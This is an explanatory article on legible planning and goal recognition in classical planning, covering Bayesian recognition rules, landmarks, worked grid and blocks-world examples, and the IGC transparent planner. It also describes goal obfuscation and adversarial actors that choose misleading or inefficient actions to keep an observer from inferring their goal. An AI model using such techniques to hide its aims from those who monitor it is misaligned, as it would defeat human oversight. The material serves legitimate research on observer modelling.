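# Legible and goal-obscuring planning in classical planning domains, and its use as an observer model for tool-calling agents

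## What is a legible plan?

Legible planning is a branch of automated planning, the field of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that find a sequence of actions leading to a goal. An ordinary planner searches for an efficient sequence that reaches the goal. A legible planner also favors actions that let an observer tell which goal the sequence serves, preferably early on. Planners can use the same methods in reverse to hide the goal. Researchers have developed these methods mostly for robots that work near people.

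MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018), in *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, illustrate the idea with two people walking towards each other in a corridor. Each has to know on which side the other will pass. People rarely say this aloud. Instead, one of them moves over earlier than they need to, and the other understands which side they will take.

The *actor* is the agent that plans and acts, and the *observer* is the person or program that watches the actor and tries to infer its goal. The observer has a fixed set of *candidate goals*. One of these is the *true goal*, which the actor knows and the observer does not. A *legible plan* is a plan whose actions let the observer identify the true goal among the candidates. The earlier the observer can do this, the more legible the plan is.

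### Facts, actions and plans

Classical planning is the simplest formal setting for studying legible plans. The world changes only when the actor acts, and each action has exactly one outcome, which the actor knows in advance. A state is a list of the facts that hold in the world. A *planning domain* specifies which facts can hold and which actions change them, and planners usually read it in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) defines an action by its preconditions (facts that must hold before the actor can take it), its negative effects (facts that stop holding) and its positive effects (facts that start to hold).

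The stock example is the blocks world, in which a hand builds towers on a table by moving one block at a time. The version in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) has four actions: the hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block, or unstack it. With the facts in a slightly different order, the first of these looks like this in PDDL:

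```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?b))
               (not (clear ?b)) (holding ?b)))
```

The symbol `?b` stands for any block. The hand can pick the block up only if the hand is empty, the block stands on the table, and the block is clear, which means that nothing lies on top of it. Afterwards those three facts no longer hold and a new one does: the hand is holding the block. (A block in the hand does not count as clear because the hand cannot stack anything on it.)

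A planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and it need not specify the whole final state. If the goal is that block A stands on block B, block C may end up anywhere. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions met when it is taken. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions. In most blocks-world problems each action costs 1, so a plan's cost is the number of actions in it. If A and B are both on the table, picking up A and stacking it on B is a plan of cost 2. No plan costs less, so this one is *optimal*. Many problems have several optimal plans.

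The observer tries to infer the actor's goal from its actions. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) defines a goal recognition problem as a planning domain, an initial state, a set of candidate goals and a sequence of observations, which may omit some of the actor's actions. The ideal answer is a set containing only the true goal.

### Why an optimal plan can leave its goal unclear

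Plans for different goals often start alike. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, gives the example of someone who gets a gun, which is a step both in going hunting and in robbing a bank. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues describe a cook who puts water on to boil and may be about to make pasta or an egg. The hunter and the cook are following efficient plans and concealing nothing, but their first steps also belong to efficient plans for other goals, so an observer has to wait until the plans differ to tell which goal is being pursued.

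MacNally and colleagues give an example from the blocks world. An actor has to stack lettered blocks into a tower that reads, from the top down, either BASH or HABS. The true goal is BASH. The optimal plan for either word begins by lifting the H and setting it on the table, since the H belongs at the bottom of one tower and at the top of the other. The opening moves of an optimal plan therefore give the observer no information about which word is the goal.

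The legible actor leaves the H where it is and picks up the S. In HABS the S is the bottom block, and an efficient plan for that word never lifts it, so this action already favours BASH. The actor then spells ASH on top of the B. By now the observer can hardly doubt that the word is BASH, but the B is at the bottom of the tower and belongs at the top, so the actor must take the tower apart to reach its goal. MacNally and colleagues let their actor put off its task, or move away from it, for as long as it takes to convey the goal.

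Persiani and Hellström define a legible plan more strictly. They compare only plans that achieve the true goal and choose the most legible of these. Under both definitions, the actor gives up some efficiency. MacNally and colleagues started from Keren and colleagues' observation that optimal behaviour can leave a goal unclear for a long time. Keren and colleagues redesigned the environment to keep this ambiguity within a bound, whereas legible planning changes the plan.

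### Legible, predictable, explicable

By 2018, researchers were describing plans as "legible", "predictable", "explicable" and "transparent", with overlapping and sometimes conflicting meanings. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) proposed a taxonomy that sorts these terms by what the observer already knows and what the observer is trying to work out.

Legibility concerns what an observer who does not know the actor's goal can infer from its first few actions. After seeing them, the observer can imagine continuations that lead to some candidate goals but perhaps not to others. The fewer goals remain, the more legible the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues draw a grid on which an agent can never move backwards and has three possible destinations. On one route, all three remain likely through the early stages, while on another the first move reveals the destination.

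Predictability concerns whether an observer who already knows the goal can tell how the actor will reach it. Suppose the grid has a single destination and several equally short routes to it. The first move makes the plan predictable only if it leaves just one of those routes open, because the observer can then tell every action that will follow.

A plan is explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal would expect. For example, a robot with an arm that sticks out might hit a wall on the direct route, so it takes a detour. The detour makes sense in the robot's model of the task, but the observer's model leaves out the arm, so the observer expects the direct route and finds the detour needlessly long. Avoiding this mismatch requires planning with both models.

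A plan can have one of these properties without the others. All the shortest routes across the grid are explicable, but the observer may be unable to predict which one the agent will take. An observer may also predict exactly how a detour will continue and still find it odd. The actor that picks up the S to signal BASH is legible, but anyone who already knew the word would find the action rather hard to explain. All three properties are matters of degree, and a plan can gain or lose them as it unfolds. For example, an action that looks pointless may make sense two steps later. Legibility matters most while the plan is running, because the final state often reveals the goal by itself. It can still help afterwards if the final state satisfies more than one candidate goal.

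One way to define legibility precisely is to count the goals the observer has not ruled out. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) uses probability instead, with the actor choosing its first actions to maximise the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal. How far the two definitions agree depends on what the observer assumes about the actor. An observer who expects only optimal plans can rule out HABS as soon as the hand lifts the S. If the observer allows for any plan that reaches the goal, however inefficient, HABS can never be ruled out, because the hand can undo every move in the blocks world and still build that word. The count then stays at two, even though the probabilities may already have shifted considerably.

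MacNally and colleagues use the term "transparent planning", which both Chakraborti and colleagues and Persiani and Hellström treat as equivalent to legible planning. "Legibility" has a different meaning in AI governance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean the capacity to present an agent's decision process, including its intermediate reasoning, in terms that people can follow. A legible plan in the planning sense includes no such account, so the observer has only the actions to go on.

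### Actors that ignore, help or obstruct the observer

What an observer can infer from an action depends on whether the actor is performing it with the observer in mind. Masters and Vered, in *What's the Context?*, list this among the assumptions that any goal recognition method must make. The terms for this distinction are older than legible planning. Kautz takes two of them, "keyhole" and "intended", from 1981 work by Cohen, Perrault and Allen.

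In *keyhole recognition*, the observer has no influence on what the actor does. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) gives the example of a drone monitoring ground targets from a great height. Masters and colleagues also use the term for cases where the actor knows about the observer but doesn't change its behavior. In *intended recognition*, the actor deliberately acts in a way the observer will understand, and legible planning is a way of computing such actions.

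In *adversarial recognition*, the actor tries to prevent the observer from inferring its goal. Geib and Goldman (2001), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents*, observed that earlier work had assumed actors were not hostile, and used computer intrusion as their example. Suppose a monitoring system reports a break-in and later reports that log files are missing. It did not observe the hacker scanning the system beforehand or deleting the logs, but the plan requires both steps, so the recogniser infers them. If the recogniser allows for at most three unobserved actions, nine sequences fit the two reports, and theft and vandalism are equally likely goals.

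Geib and Goldman's hacker hides its actions from the observer. An actor can also hide its goal while the observer sees every action, by choosing actions that suit several candidate goals. Chakraborti and colleagues describe this *goal obfuscation* as the inverse of legibility, since the actor tries to keep many goals plausible while a legible actor tries to reduce their number. The observer may not know which kind of actor it is watching. Masters and colleagues remark that almost any behaviour may turn out in retrospect to have been adversarial. Lifting the S is good evidence for BASH if the actor is helpful or indifferent, but poor evidence if the actor wants to mislead.

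The legible planner of MacNally and colleagues assumes an actor that knows about the observer and wants to influence its beliefs, which takes it out of the keyhole setting. Slightly oddly, the observer still interprets each action as a step in a more or less efficient plan, as if the actor paid no attention to being watched. The actor's signals can therefore work without the observer recognising them as signals.

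### From robot arms to discrete plans

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa introduced the formal notion of legibility in robotics in 2013. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) sets out the theory with the example of a robot hand that reaches for one of two objects on a table. If the hand goes straight to its target, the motion is predictable, because anyone who knew the target would expect it. But an observer who does not know the target cannot tell from the first part of a straight reach which object the hand will take. A hand that swings out to the side, away from the wrong object, takes a less expected path but shows its target sooner.

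A robot's motion is legible if it helps an observer infer the goal from the action, as when someone sees coffee beans going into a grinder and infers that the goal is a cup of coffee. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, such as beans going into the grinder when the goal is coffee. Roboticists had tended to assume that predictable motion would also be legible, but Dragan and Srinivasa argued that the two properties depend on inferences in opposite directions, a distinction they took from the psychologists Csibra and Gergely. They compare legible motion to the neat handwriting people use for a reader, and predictable motion to the habitual handwriting they use in a diary.

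Exaggeration helps only up to a point. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports an experiment in which 297 people watched videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals and were asked to stop the video once they felt sure of the goal. The dot's path had seven versions, ranging from direct to a very wide swing. Moderate exaggeration led to earlier correct answers than the direct path, but wider swings brought no further gain. In a follow-up, 90 people gave their answers at the halfway mark, and both accuracy and confidence were higher for the moderate swing than for either extreme. With the widest swing, people were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither goal. The planner's model did not allow for that answer, because its observer always chooses one of the candidate goals.

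The idea then spread to discrete planning. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) traces legibility research from Dragan and colleagues, through work on deterministic and then stochastic actions, to teams of agents. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) gave legibility and goal obfuscation a shared set of definitions, and Persiani and Hellström translated the robotics formalism into PDDL in a form that existing planners can use.

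A planner can reasonably assume that people expect a moving hand to take a short path. Chakraborti and colleagues note that tasks made up of discrete actions have no such default, because people may have very different ideas of how to do them. Much of the work they survey nevertheless gives the actor and observer the same model of the task. Persiani and Hellström argue that legibility depends on the observer's model of the actor, which may be wrong, and that the planner needs its own estimate of that model. The *observer model* is the planner's assumption about how the observer forms beliefs about the goal from actions, and a plan is legible only relative to it.

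Discrete actions also limit how much an actor can exaggerate. A hand can swing a little further to the right, but a planner in the blocks world can only lift the S or leave it. In some problems, no available sequence of actions separates the true goal well from the others. Persiani and Hellström point out that even the most legible plan may then leave the observer unsure of the goal.

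## How does an observer infer a goal from actions?

Goal recognition infers an actor's goal from its actions, the reverse of planning, which finds actions that reach a given goal. Older recognition programs mostly compared observed actions with a handwritten library of plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner. Its recogniser needs only a planning domain, an initial state and a set of candidate goals, and it generates plans for each goal as needed. This suits legible planning, because an actor can run the same recogniser on its own possible actions to predict what an observer would conclude from each.

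### Bayes' rule on a small grid

The observer starts with a prior probability P(G) for each candidate goal G. After seeing a sequence of actions O, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

```
P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / Z
```

P(G | O) is the *goal posterior*, the probability the observer gives to G after seeing the actions O. P(O | G) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an actor with goal G would have produced those actions. Z is the sum of P(O | G) × P(G) over all the candidates, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1. In experiments, every candidate usually has the same prior, P(G). The likelihood is harder to determine because the observer has to estimate how an actor with each goal would behave, and recognition methods differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

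We can compare them on a small grid. The actor moves one cell up, down, left or right, and each move costs 1. It starts at (0,0), with goal A at (−2,4) and goal B at (2,4), so each goal is six steps away. Suppose the observer sees only the first step. A step up leaves the actor five steps from both goals, while a step left leaves it five steps from A and seven from B.

### Keeping the goals that fit an optimal plan

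Under the 2009 rule, the observer keeps a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order, possibly with other actions in between, and discards it otherwise. If the agent steps left, the shortest route to B has length 8 instead of 6, so the observer discards B and keeps A. If the agent steps up, the observer keeps both.

To check this with a planner, Ramírez and Geffner turn the observations into extra goals. They give each observed action a copy that also adds a marker fact recording the observation. Each copy after the first requires the previous observation's marker, which keeps the observations in order. The planner then finds a lowest-cost plan for the goal alone and another for the goal together with all the markers. If the two plans have the same cost, an actor following an optimal plan for that goal could have produced the observations,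 and the goal stays in the set.

The rule works even if the observer misses some actions, but not if the agent acts inefficiently. On the grid, no optimal plan for either goal includes a step down, so an observer who saw one would discard both goals. The rule also doesn't rank the goals that remain.

### Comparing plans with and without the observed actions

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner addressed both problems in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. In their example, an actor wanders across a larger grid with six possible destinations. It eventually reaches one, but its route fits no optimal plan for any of the six, so the 2009 rule would discard them all.

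The 2010 rule compares two costs for each goal. One is c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions. The other is c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not contain all of them in order. The likelihood depends on the difference:

```
Δ(G)     = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)
P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ(G)))
```

If the observed actions raise the plan cost of reaching G, Δ is positive and the likelihood is below one half. If the plan cost is the same with or without them, Δ is zero and the likelihood is one half. If every plan for G contains them, Δ is minus infinity and the likelihood is 1. The positive constant β sets how strongly Δ affects the likelihood.

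On the small grid, the cheapest plan for A costs 6 with a step left and 6 without it, so the likelihood of the step given A is 0.5. For B, the costs are 8 and 6, which gives a likelihood of 0.12 when β = 1. With equal priors, the posterior for A is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.12), or about 0.81. After a step up, each goal has a posterior of 0.5.

An unmodified planner can compute both costs. Each observed action again adds a marker fact, but only if the marker for the previous observation holds. The last marker therefore holds only after the actor has taken all the observed actions in order. The recogniser runs the planner twice for each goal G, once to find a plan that reaches G with this marker true and once to find a plan that reaches G with it false. A set of 20 candidate goals therefore produces 40 planning problems.

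The formula assumes that a plan becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. As an approximation, the observer considers only the lowest-cost plan of each sort and does not add up the probabilities of the others. On the small grid, for example, 15 shortest routes lead to A. Ten begin with a step up and five with a step left, yet both steps get a likelihood of 0.5. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this and consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more likely than high-cost ones and few plans tie for the lowest cost.

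MacNally and colleagues, whose legible planner uses this rule as one of its observer models, appear to have misprinted the formula. They define Δ in the same way but give the likelihood as 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), with an extra minus sign. With that formula, a step left would give B a posterior of 0.64, although the actor has just moved away from B. In their own description of the rule, the observer prefers goals with a small Δ, which agrees with the original paper. Ramírez and Geffner's later restatement in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, which extends the approach to actors with uncertain actions and incomplete information, also agrees with the original.

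Ramírez and Geffner tested the 2010 rule in six domains, giving the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the actions in a hidden plan. In one domain, a blocks world with 20 possible words, a recogniser using an optimal planner always had the true word among its top-ranked candidates. An average of six words tied for first place when it had 10% of the actions, and about two when it had half, but with half of the actions it took about 24 minutes per problem. Using a planner that stopped at the first plan it found cut this to under a minute, but the true word was then among the top candidates in only 54% of problems, and in none when the recogniser had 10% of the actions.

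A legible planner has to predict the observer's beliefs for many possible actions, so it would have to run the recogniser many times. Much of the later work has therefore been aimed at reducing the computation that recognition requires.

### Using only the current state

*Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) simplifies the 2010 rule in two stages. It first replaces c(G, not O) with c(G), the cost of an optimal plan for G. The two costs differ only when every optimal plan for G contains the observed actions. This replacement works in any classical domain, and the recogniser has to compute c(G) only once.

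In the second stage they removed the history. If the observer knows which state the actor is in now, it can split the cost of reaching G into what the actor has already spent and what remains. The amount already spent is the same for every candidate goal, so it cannot affect which goal ranks higher. The observer needs only the difference between the remaining cost and the original cost:

```
c(current state, G) − c(start, G)
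```

The goal with the lowest value ranks first. A simple way to turn these values into probabilities is to give each goal the weight

```
exp( c(start, G) − c(current state, G) )
```

and divide by the sum of the weights. After a step left, A is five steps away and B is seven. Their weights are exp(6 − 5) = 2.72 and exp(6 − 7) = 0.37, so the posterior for A is about 0.88. Priors multiply the weights as usual. If the observer had thought B nine times as likely as A beforehand, the step left would raise A from 0.10 to only 0.45.

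Masters and Sardina put the cost difference into the same S-shaped function as the 2010 rule instead of this plain exponential, which gives 0.73 for the step left. Their proof guarantees the ranking of the goals, but not the probabilities, for any weight that falls as the cost difference rises. The plain exponential has the further advantage that the posterior is exactly the same whether or not it includes the cost of the actions already taken. Including that cost would multiply every goal's weight by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

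The table shows what each rule gives for the first step on the grid, with β = 1 and equal priors.

| First step | 2009 rule keeps | P(A), 2010 rule | P(A), current state, S-shaped | P(A), current state, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | A and B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left | A | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Down | neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A step left favours A under all three rules, but the probabilities differ enough to matter to a planner that has to raise the observer's belief above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, one step would be enough under the exponential weights but not under the other two rules.

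An actor heading for A can start an optimal six-step plan by going left or up, so it can reveal its goal early without taking a longer route. Under the exponential weights, the posterior for A is 0.98 if the actor starts by going left twice, but still 0.50 if it starts by going up four times, with only two steps left. The actor in the BASH and HABS example had no such choice, because every optimal plan for either word began with the same moves.

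The simplification is valid only if the observer knows the start, each action's outcome is certain, and the actor cares about cost. The observer must also know enough of the current state to work out the remaining costs. On a map, the actor's location is enough, but in other domains a single observation often is not. Masters and Sardina give the example of someone who loads a gun and then arrives at an airport, and who may be planning to shoot an ambassador or go on holiday. The arrival alone does not show whether the person is carrying a gun or a suitcase. An observer that knows the initial state and sees every action can work out the current state, but one that misses actions may not be able to.

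The simplified formula can also rank goals differently from the 2010 rule when the observed actions lie on optimal routes to several goals and on every optimal route to at least one of them. If a third goal, C, is added at (0,4), directly above the start, a step up begins the only shortest route to C, and avoiding that step would lengthen the route from 4 steps to 6. The 2010 rule therefore gives C a posterior of 0.47 and the other two goals 0.27 each, while the simplified formula gives each goal one third. Ramírez and Geffner defend their result by arguing that C predicts the step better than the other goals do. Masters and Sardina reply that the rule does not apply this reasoning consistently. They describe a map with two shortest routes to one goal and 3,003 to another, where the rule gives both goals the same probability after a step that lies on shortest routes to each.

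This exception seems to be rare on open maps. Masters and Sardina never encountered it in the randomly generated problems they used to test an earlier version of the formula in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*. When they built a case by hand, the 2010 rule gave the favoured goal a probability of 0.342 and the other two 0.329 each. The exception is more common on transport networks, where a passenger on the only direct line may get off at any of several stops.

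On maps of connected rooms where the observer had seen the first fifth of an optimal path, the simplified formula took about 3 seconds per problem, compared with about 95 for the 2010 rule. But it uses only the actor's current state, so it ignores how the actor got there. If the actor steps left and then back to the start, the posterior returns to 0.50, so a legible planner using this observer model loses a signal when it retraces its steps. Masters and Sardina concede that someone who walks straight towards an airport gate should perhaps seem more likely to be going there than someone who has zigzagged between several gates, and that their formula does not distinguish the two.

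### Counting landmarks

A *landmark* is a fact or action that every plan for a goal must include. To put block A on block B, for example, the hand must at some point hold A while B is clear. An observer can count how many of a goal's landmarks the actor has achieved without computing the cost of any plan.

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* uses an existing algorithm to find landmarks by working backwards from the goal. If every action that produces a needed fact requires some other fact, the other fact is a possible landmark. The algorithm removes the actions that could produce it and checks whether the goal is still reachable in a simplified problem where actions have no negative effects. If the goal is unreachable, the fact is a landmark. Finding every landmark is as hard as planning, so the algorithm finds only a subset. It needs to run only once for each recognition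 problem, whereas the 2010 rule calls the planner again after each new observation.

In one example, an actor is building a tower that spells RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees it lift E off A and stack E on D. The initial state and these two actions account for 6 of the 10 landmarks the algorithm found for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD. The *goal-completion* score averages the fraction of landmarks achieved for each fact in the goal, which gives RED 0.66, SAD 0.58 and BED 0.54. The *uniqueness* score gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share. A landmark counts 1 if it belongs to one goal and a third if it belongs to all three. RED then scores 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42. Both scores correctly rank RED first. If the observer has missed some actions, the method assumes that the actor has achieved any landmarks that had to come before the observed ones.

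These scores are not probabilities. MacNally and colleagues turn landmark counts into a likelihood for their legible planner. A goal's likelihood is proportional to the number of its landmarks among the observations, divided by the number of candidate goals whose landmarks overlap with its own.

The landmark paper proves that if the observer sees every action of a complete plan and no candidate goal is part of another, the true goal always has the highest goal-completion score, possibly tied with others. This guarantee is of limited use for legible planning, where the observer needs to recognise the goal before the plan is complete. Landmarks can also be uninformative early on. On an open grid, the actor can avoid any particular cell between the start and the goal, so the only single cells that are landmarks are the start and the goal. A step left then adds nothing to the score of A or B,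 although the cost-based rules already favour A. Landmarks work better in domains such as the blocks world, where the actor must take particular intermediate steps to reach a goal.

### What the observer has to know

All these methods assume that the observer has a fixed set of candidate goals, an accurate model of the domain and the right action costs, and that the actor is at least roughly rational. Ramírez and Geffner describe the model as "shared between agent and observer except for the true goal".

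The set of candidates has to include the true goal because the posteriors add up to 1 whether or not it is included. If the actor on the grid steps down, towards a third place the observer has not considered, the observer still gives A and B a probability of 0.50 each. It gives the same probabilities after a step up, which is a sensible way to start towards either goal. The 2009 rule instead leaves an empty set after a step down, which is a sign that something is wrong. Listing the possible goals is easy for a grid with two destinations, but much harder for a software agent that accepts open-ended requests.

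The observer also needs the same model of the domain as the actor. Suppose walls block the cells above and to the right of the start, and the observer does not know about them. An actor heading for B must first move left or down. If it moves left, the observer gives A a posterior of 0.88. Mistakes about action costs also mislead the observer. If the actor avoids certain cells because they are slippery, an observer that assigns every move a cost of 1 will take the detour as evidence about the goal.

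β sets how rational the observer assumes the actor to be. Ramírez and Geffner call this assumption "soft rationality". An actor with a large β nearly always takes the action that looks best, while one with a small β acts almost at random. In the exponential formula, β multiplies the cost difference, so a step left gives A a posterior of 0.98 with β = 2, but only 0.73 with β = 0.5. The observer's confidence therefore depends partly on the value chosen for β. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) proposed a formula that automatically lowers this confidence when the actor's behaviour looks inefficient.

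A softer assumption about rationality helps when the actor makes random mistakes, but it helps little when the actor is inefficient on purpose. An actor that wants to hide that its goal is A can step right first, and the observer will favour B at any positive value of β.

### How a planner's habits affect the tests

Tests of goal recognition usually satisfy these assumptions by design. Researchers choose a goal, have a planner generate a plan for it, delete some of the actions and give the rest to the recogniser. The actor is a planner that uses the same domain model as the observer.

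Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, argue that the standard datasets are too easy. Planners with similar search methods generated all of them, so they do not test a recogniser on different plans for the same goal. On the small grid, this would be like testing a recogniser on only one of the 15 shortest routes to A. If the planner always went left first, the recogniser would do well, but we would learn little about how it handles actors that go up first.

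To correct for this, Abdelwahed and colleagues used a planner that returns several plans per problem to generate five plans for each goal in an existing dataset. They then deleted actions at random and ran the landmark recogniser on all five plans. In a blocks-world example with half of the actions deleted, the recogniser identified the right tower from only one of the five.

They then measured performance under increasingly strict requirements for how many of the five versions the recogniser had to get right. With 10% of the actions visible, the share of its selected goals that were correct fell from 81% with no such requirement to 13% when it had to be right on all five. With half visible, the share fell from 91% to 54%, and with all visible, from 95% to 93%. Accuracy, which also gives credit for each wrong goal the recogniser rejects, fell less, from 95% to 76% with 10% of the actions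 visible.

These figures probably overstate the effect of the planner's habits. Being right five times out of five is harder than being right once, even if the plans are all equally easy to recognise. The five versions also differ in which actions were randomly deleted, and the experiment does not separate this from differences between the plans. When every action is visible, so nothing is deleted, both scores hardly change, but by then the recogniser has seen the actor reach its goal. The results do show that success on one plan for a goal is weak evidence of success on another when the observer misses most of the actions. Legible plans are a particularly hard case for these tests, because the actor chooses them for what they reveal and an ordinary planner might never produce them.

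## How can a planner reveal its goal early?

MacNally and colleagues built a classical planner that uses a goal-recognition rule to choose the actions that reveal the most about its goal to an observer.

MacNally and colleagues wanted robots to signal through their actions because explicit messages need a protocol that both sides know, and a person supervising a team of robots could not follow them all if each one announced its intentions aloud. Signalling by action requires only that the actor and the observer agree on what natural behaviour looks like. They point to an experiment in which an adult repeatedly knocks into a closed cupboard to show a toddler, who cannot yet follow speech, that the adult wants to put something inside. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) combines the two kinds of signal in a planner that chooses both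 actions and explicit messages.

### The task and the observer stereotype

MacNally and colleagues define a transparent planning task as a tuple of nine parts:

```
⟨ X, A, s0, Ω, q, Goals, G*, P(G | O), Prob ⟩
```

X is the set of variables that describe the world, A is the set of actions, and s0 is the initial state. Ω and q describe what the actor can sense, but the experiments don't use them because the actor always knows the full state. Goals is the set of candidate goals, and G* is the true one. An ordinary planning problem needs only X, A, s0 and G*.

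The last two parts describe the observer. P(G | O) is the rule the observer uses to turn a sequence of actions into a posterior over the goals, and Prob is the observer's prior over them. Together they form the *observer stereotype*. The actor assumes this standard type of observer when it plans, and doesn't learn anything about the particular observer it faces.

The paper uses three stereotypes, all with equal priors. One applies Ramírez and Geffner's 2009 rule, which keeps only the goals that fit an optimal plan. Another applies their 2010 rule, which compares plan costs with and without the observed actions. The third, the landmark stereotype, counts how many of each goal's landmarks appear among the observed actions.

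### Planning over the observer's beliefs

To search for informative actions, the planner needs a model in which an action can change what the observer believes. MacNally and colleagues translate the task into a Goal POMDP, a kind of partially observable Markov decision process, which is a standard model for an agent that does not know exactly which state it is in. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state and looks for actions that make those probabilities meet a desired condition. For example, a robot unsure of its location might act until it is nearly certain of being at the charging station.

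The uncertainty here is the observer's. The translation adds one hidden variable, y, to the description of the world. For each candidate goal G, y has a possible value "the observer knows that G is the true goal". The initial probabilities of these values equal the observer's prior. Actions don't change y itself, but each action changes the probabilities to those given by the recognition rule.

The recognition rule determines y, the observer's belief about the goal, regardless of whether a goal currently holds in the world. Suppose the kitchen and the garden are both candidate goals, and a robot passes through the kitchen on its way to the garden. If y depended on which goals currently hold, the observer would have to conclude that the kitchen was the goal as soon as the robot got there.

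The experiments use a simpler setup, in which every action has one certain outcome and the assumed observer is a known formula. The actor can therefore calculate the observer's posterior after any sequence of actions. The planner can then search through pairs of world state and posterior, much as an ordinary planner searches through world states.

Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, object to calling this model a POMDP. A POMDP tracks the acting agent's beliefs and updates them from what the agent observes, whereas this model tracks an observer's beliefs and doesn't update them through observations. Their alternative, the observer-aware Markov decision process, treats the observer's belief as a function of everything the actor has done so far. The objection does not affect the results, but their version makes it easier to see that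 two routes to the same world state can leave the observer with different beliefs.

### When the goal counts as conveyed

The actor has conveyed its goal when the true goal leads every other candidate by a fixed margin. With n candidate goals, the condition is:

```
P(G* | O) ≥ 1/n + (highest posterior of any other goal)
```

A simpler condition would require only that no other goal has a higher posterior. If the priors are equal, this condition would hold before the actor does anything, because all goals would be tied.

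The margin becomes much less demanding as the number of candidate goals grows. With two candidates, the true goal needs a posterior of at least 0.75. With more candidates, the required posterior is lowest when all the other goals are equally likely, at (2n − 1)/n² for n goals. This gives 0.36 for five goals, 0.19 for ten and just under 0.10 for twenty. If only one of the other nineteen goals remains plausible, the true goal needs 0.525. The true goal can therefore stand out enough to meet the condition while the observer is far from sure of it. With twenty candidates, the observer may still think it about 90% likely that the actor wants something else.

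The planner also needs a way to compare sequences of actions, so it receives a reward after each action. The reward is minus the Euclidean distance between the observer's posterior and the distribution that assigns probability 1 to the true goal and 0 to the rest. With two goals, this distance is √2 × (1 − P(G*)), where P(G*) is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal. It falls from 0.71 when the observer considers both goals equally likely to 0 when the observer is certain of the true goal.

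A plan's utility is its average reward. Averaging favours plans that convince the observer early, because every action taken while the observer is still in doubt lowers the average. The utility does not penalise extra actions or reward progress towards the true goal, so a ten-action plan that keeps the observer nearly certain throughout scores as well as a two-action plan that does the same.

Any sequence of actions that ends with the condition met is a valid plan, even if the actor has not yet achieved G*. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a single action can therefore be a complete transparent plan.

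### Choosing one action at a time

MacNally and colleagues named their planner IGC, for "implicit goal communication". It plans online. It searches ahead, takes only the first action of the best sequence it finds, and searches again before each new action.

Miura and Zilberstein prove that planning for an observer who applies Bayes' rule is NP-hard even when every action's outcome is certain, so no known algorithm always finds the best signal quickly. IGC keeps its search short by discarding most of the states it generates.

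The planner does so with 1-BFWS, a search method that *A Polynomial Planning Algorithm that Beats LAMA and FF* (Lipovetzky and Geffner, 2017) developed for ordinary planning. The method keeps a state only if it contains a fact that was not true in any state generated earlier in the search. In the blocks world, the first state in which the hand holds the S block passes this test. A later state that only recombines facts from earlier states fails, even if the combination is new.

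IGC applies the same test to beliefs as well as facts. It rounds each goal's posterior to two decimal places and treats the result as another feature of the state. If a sequence of actions gives BASH a posterior of 0.83 for the first time, IGC keeps the resulting state even if the blocks are in a familiar position. It explores the states that pass in order of utility, highest first. The search ends when IGC finds a state that meets the condition. If it runs out of states first, it heads for the one with the highest utility.

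This pruning can remove the only route to a solution. In Lipovetzky and Geffner's tests on 1,676 problems from planning competitions, 1-BFWS solved 1,234, almost the same number as the older planner FF, and its average time was about a ninth of FF's. On 374 others, it ran out of states without finding a plan. Their version searched for ordinary goals, so these figures do not apply to IGC, but IGC can also miss a signal that exists.

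The recognition rule takes most of the computing time because each state in the search needs a new posterior. IGC uses an approximation of the 2010 rule with β = 1. It estimates plan costs from a simplified problem in which actions have no negative effects, rather than using optimal plan costs.

This works reasonably well for c(G, O), the cost of a plan that contains the observed actions, but not for c(G, not O), the cost of one that doesn't. At the start of a plan, the actor has not completed the observed sequence, so the requirement to avoid it is already met and doesn't affect the estimate. MacNally and colleagues therefore let the plan follow the observed actions up to some point, require a different action there, and estimate the cost of reaching the goal from then on. They repeat this for each point where the plan could diverge and take the lowest total. The search can reuse the lowest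 total from the previous state, so it needs only one new estimate per state.

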